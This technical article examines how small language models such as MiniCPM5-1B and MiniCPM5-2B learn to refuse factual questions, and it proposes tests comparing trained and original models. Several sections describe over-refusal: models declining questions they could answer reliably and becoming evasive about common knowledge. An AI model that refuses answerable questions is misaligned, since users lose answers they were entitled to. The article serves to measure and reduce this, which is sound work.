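summed over the words that either model considers most likely. Suppose the student gives 60% to an invented name and 40% to "I", the start of "I don't know", while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.15. It would be zero if the two models agreed. Because the student practises on its own text, the method avoids the exposure bias of ordinary distillation. But the penalty replaces the check on whether the answer is correct, so the student learns to refuse where the teacher does, whether or not the teacher's refusals are well placed.

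OpenBMB's description omits the most important detail here, the reward for closed-book questions. OpenBMB doesn't specify whether a refusal earned more than a wrong answer, or whether any questions had "I don't know" as their target. Rewarding only correct answers usually makes refusals disappear, as it did in TruthRL, so something in the training probably favoured refusals. The closed-book teacher may have been trained with separate rewards for correct answers, refusals and wrong answers, or the supervised examples may have included refusals.

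Outsiders could narrow down the cause, because OpenBMB has also published the supervised data and the model from before reinforcement learning. If that earlier model already declines almost everything, the supervised stage caused the refusals. OpenBMB reports that the later stages raised scores on mathematics, code and instruction-following by about 16 points on average, but gives no comparison for factual questions.

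### Two other small models that often decline

MiniCPM5-2B, released in September, attempted 29% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The table compares it with Qwen3.5 9B, using figures from the same month. The wrong-answer column and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score | Correct, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
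|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | −53 | 19% |

The evidence that MiniCPM5-2B selectively declines questions it is more likely to get wrong is better than for the 1-billion-parameter model. If it had declined questions at random, it would get about 28% right when answering all of them. A 2.6-billion-parameter model almost certainly doesn't know that much, since Qwen3.5 9B, with more than three times as many parameters, gets only 16%. MiniCPM5-2B's refusals must therefore have removed more wrong answers than random refusals would. How many correct answers they removed is unknown.

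OpenBMB distilled 16 specialized models into MiniCPM5-2B. It lists mathematics, code, agentic tasks and writing among the specialized models' subjects. It does not list closed-book questions, although the published reinforcement learning data includes general knowledge. The two models may therefore have learned to refuse in different ways.

AI9Stars released G9v3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, on July 23, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *G9v3-3B*. Its hallucination rate of 12% was the second lowest on the original leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues. The AI9Stars model card gives the architecture, the context length and instructions for running the model, but no training data, training method or test results, so it doesn't explain the rate. Models with the same 12% rate can also have very different net scores. With an accuracy of 8%, G9v3-3B would have a net score of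 about −3, and with an accuracy of 1%, about −11.

All these results come from the original questions, so they shouldn't be compared with the current ranking from Artificial Analysis.

### A stricter threshold or better separation

The developer can compare the trained model with the original when both answer the same share of questions, to find out whether a lower hallucination rate comes from a stricter threshold for answering or from better separation of right from wrong answers.

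Suppose a model answers every question in a set of 1,000 and gets 200 right. After training, it answers 250 of them and gets 150 right. Its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 12%, and its net score rises from −60 to +5. The original model would have got about 50 right if it had answered 250 questions chosen at random, so the trained model is clearly selective.

Random refusal is too easy a standard, because the original model's confidence already gives some indication of which answers are likely to be right. A more informative test is to rank the original's answers by confidence, as for the curve of error rate against coverage, and count how many of the top 250 are correct.

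| Correct among the original's 250 most confident answers | What the training did |
|---|---|
| 110 | Added 40 correct answers at the same coverage |
| 150 | Taught the model to apply a cut-off that it could already have used |
| 170 | Selected worse than a simple cut-off would have |

In the middle case, the training may still be worth keeping, because a model that declines by itself needs only one response per question, whereas measuring confidence by agreement among ten answers takes ten. But this outcome isn't evidence of better judgement. RLCR's results on HotpotQA were an example of the middle case.

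A weak confidence measure makes the original model look worse than it is, which can change the result of the comparison. The developer should therefore try several measures on separate questions and use the best one. The original model with a prompt that invites refusal is another easy baseline to run, and on Natural Questions it beat both of the trained models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

A gain of 40 correct answers might still reflect better recall rather than better selection, because reinforcement learning can make stored facts easier to retrieve. The developer can check this by also making the trained model answer every question. If it still gets about 200 right, the gain came from selection. If it now gets 260 right, at least part of the gain came from recall. This check works only if the trained model answers when told to, and a model with a strong tendency to refuse may not.

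Yona and colleagues recommend a similar test that holds the error rate fixed instead of the coverage. They object that many claimed reductions in hallucination only move along an existing trade-off, and ask researchers to show that a method keeps more correct answers than the baseline at the same error rate. In the example, 40% of the trained model's answers are wrong. If the original model must drop all but its 120 most confident answers to reach that error rate, it keeps 72 correct ones, compared with 150 after training. They want this comparison at several error rates, because a method that beats the baseline at one may not at another.

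MiniCPM5-1B gave at most about 150 correct or wrong answers to 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions. At the same rate, it would give about 15 on a set of 600, too few to compare its refusals with any confidence measure. A developer would need a set of easier questions, at least a few hundred of which the model attempts.

Chance affects the comparison less when both versions answer the same questions. Suppose 60 questions have a correct answer only from the trained model, and 20 have one only among the original's confident answers. The difference is 40, with a standard error of about 9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts were 45 and 35, the difference would be 10 with the same standard error, and the developer would need more questions.

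### Stating uncertainty instead of refusing

Even a model that is good at choosing which questions to answer withholds some correct answers. In simulations by Yona and colleagues, this loss became negligible only when discrimination reached about 0.95, well above what they found for any current method on knowledge-based questions. They argue that models should therefore answer uncertain questions and say how uncertain they are. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count as one.

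Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is right on 60 of them. It would have to decline all 100 questions to avoid the 40 errors, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If it instead answers every question and marks each answer as uncertain, the user gets 60 correct answers and a reason to check all 100.

A model's warnings have to vary with the answer, because hedging everything in the same way doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues propose *faithful uncertainty*, in which the model's wording matches its tendency to contradict itself. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a different one. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, since the model needs access only to its own state and not to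 the truth. The drawback is that the model will state with full confidence any misconception it repeats every time. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

They also answer two objections. The first is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a warning can be limited to the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. The second is that models may contain a hidden signal of truth that better methods could extract. They welcome the search for this signal but doubt that one exists for the whole range of rare facts.

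Training a model to express doubt is harder than it sounds, because base models rarely do it and need examples, which go out of date just as refusal labels do. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. One way to detect this is to ask about rare names whose facts the model knows and obscure facts about famous people, repeating each question ten times. If the model's warnings are faithful, they should track how much the ten answers disagree, not how rare the name is.

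For a small model, hedging makes the most sense near the threshold and little sense far below it. If the trained model in the worked example still knows what the original did, the 750 questions it declines include about 50 that it could answer correctly. Answering them all with a warning would give the user about 50 correct answers and 700 wrong ones. Few people would want guesses with a 7% chance of being right, even with a warning. A small model probably needs three responses: a plain answer, a hedged answer and a refusal.

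The usual benchmarks can't give credit for hedging. Under the grading rules that Haas and colleagues clarified, a hesitant response that settles on a wrong answer counts as wrong. A developer who trains a model to hedge will therefore have to report the accuracy of plain and hedged answers separately.

### Refusing so that another system can answer

Plain refusal makes more sense when the software can pass the question to a search engine or a larger model. The user still gets an answer, so an unnecessary refusal only adds some delay and expense. A program can also act on a fixed refusal message more reliably than on a sentence with "probably" in it.

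The right threshold then depends on the backup. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1. If the small model is right with probability *p*, the backup with probability *b*, and passing the question on costs *k* points, the small model should answer only when

2p − 1 > 2b − 1 − k, or p > b − k/2

With a backup that is right 80% of the time and a deduction of 0.2 points for each use of it, the threshold is 70%. The model in the worked example is right on only 60% of the questions it answers, so it answers too many to be used with this backup. It gets 150 questions right, and the backup gets 600 of the other 750 right, for a total of 750 right answers. Sending every question to the backup would give 800. A stricter model that answered 100 questions and got 90 right would raise the total to 810, even though it would look over-cautious on its own. These figures assume that the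 backup does equally well on every question, but it may do worse on questions that are hard for the small model.

Small models can search well even when they can answer few questions from memory. MiniCPM5-2B answered 8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly from memory, but OpenBMB reports that it scored 88.7% on a set of 103 text questions from GAIA that call for search, compared with 47.9% for Qwen3.5 2B. Knowledge still helps a model choose what to look up. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, for which a model should search for "Model Context Protocol" rather than an invented expansion such as "Multi Client Persistence".

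Yona and colleagues would not see this as an argument against them, because they think a model's uncertainty should control when it searches and how far it trusts what it finds. They say current search agents often look things up needlessly, and warn that good search results can hide a model's poor judgement of what it knows until a search fails. The real disagreement is about cases like a phone with no connection, where the model has nothing to pass the question to and a hedged answer may be worth more than a refusal.

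### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure compares a trained model with the version from just before the training. The developer should set the pass marks, including the penalty for an error and the largest acceptable loss of correct answers, before seeing any results. The numerical limits below are suggestions, not established standards.

1. Fix the test conditions. Use the prompt, reasoning mode, randomness and length limit that users will have, and grade both versions with the same grader. A Hugging Face user, Zephinue, got 3 of 30 competition mathematics problems right with MiniCPM5-1B, against a published figure of about 40%, and OpenBMB put the gap down mainly to the limit on response length. In a test of refusal, a response cut off before its answer could pass for an abstention.

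2. Collect easy and hard questions. Ask the original model each question ten times, and sort the questions into those it always gets right, sometimes gets right and never gets right. Include at least 300 in the first group. Also include a few facts that nearly everyone knows. One user told OpenBMB that most 1-billion-parameter models name Mercury as the third planet from the sun, although many of them, MiniCPM5-1B included, can list the planets in order. That is an anecdote, but a set of difficult questions would never reveal such a failure.

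3. Compare the versions at equal coverage. Test the trained model against the original's most confident answers, and repeat the comparison at one or two error rates that matter for the application. If the trained model does no better, decide whether its convenience is worth the training.

4. Count the correct answers lost. Totals are not enough here, because new correct answers can conceal lost ones. A table like the one after this list tracks each question. Among questions the original got right all ten times, refusals above about 5% should be a reason to reject the model or train it again.

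5. Test unfamiliar topics and question types. The training for MiniCPM5-1B included TriviaQA and NQ-Open, so a good result on those would say little about its judgement elsewhere. Choose subjects that the training left out, report each separately, and mix answerable questions with similar ones about invented things. If the model selects well only on familiar subjects, it has probably learned which kinds of question to refuse.

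6. Test other abilities. Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to decline obscure questions can make it evasive about common knowledge and less helpful with reasoning, code and creative work. Run tests of mathematics, code, instruction-following and summaries of supplied texts, and count refusals as well as errors. A test of factual questions alone would have missed R-Tuning's effect on school mathematics.

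7. Change the prompts. Rephrase the questions, add ordinary spelling mistakes, and remove any invitation to say "I don't know". If the model has a reasoning mode, test with it on and off. MiniCPM5-1B's 1% rate comes from the mode without reasoning, in which OpenBMB reports that it solves 3.5% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 40.4% with reasoning. A developer who wants both the low rate and the mathematics can't assume that one mode provides them.

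8. Repeat the main tests on the compressed weights. OpenBMB offers a 4-bit version of MiniCPM5-1B for Apple computers, but Artificial Analysis lists the model at 16-bit precision, so its scores presumably describe that version. Compression could remove some facts without making the model any less willing to answer questions about them. Compare the compressed versions of both models, and check how many answers the trained model changes from correct to wrong when compressed.

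For the fourth step, the worked example might look like this:

| Original model's answer | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Declined after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 5 | 55 | 200 |
| Wrong | 10 | 95 | 695 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 750 | 1,000 |

After training, the model got 60 questions wrong or declined them that it had previously answered correctly, and it gained 10 new correct answers, for a net loss of 50. Of the 60 losses, 55 were refusals. Some of these may have been reasonable, because a single correct answer can be a lucky guess. If the original model got 40 of the 55 right only two or three times in ten, declining those questions was reasonable. If it got most of the 55 right every time, the training taught the model to decline questions it could answer reliably.
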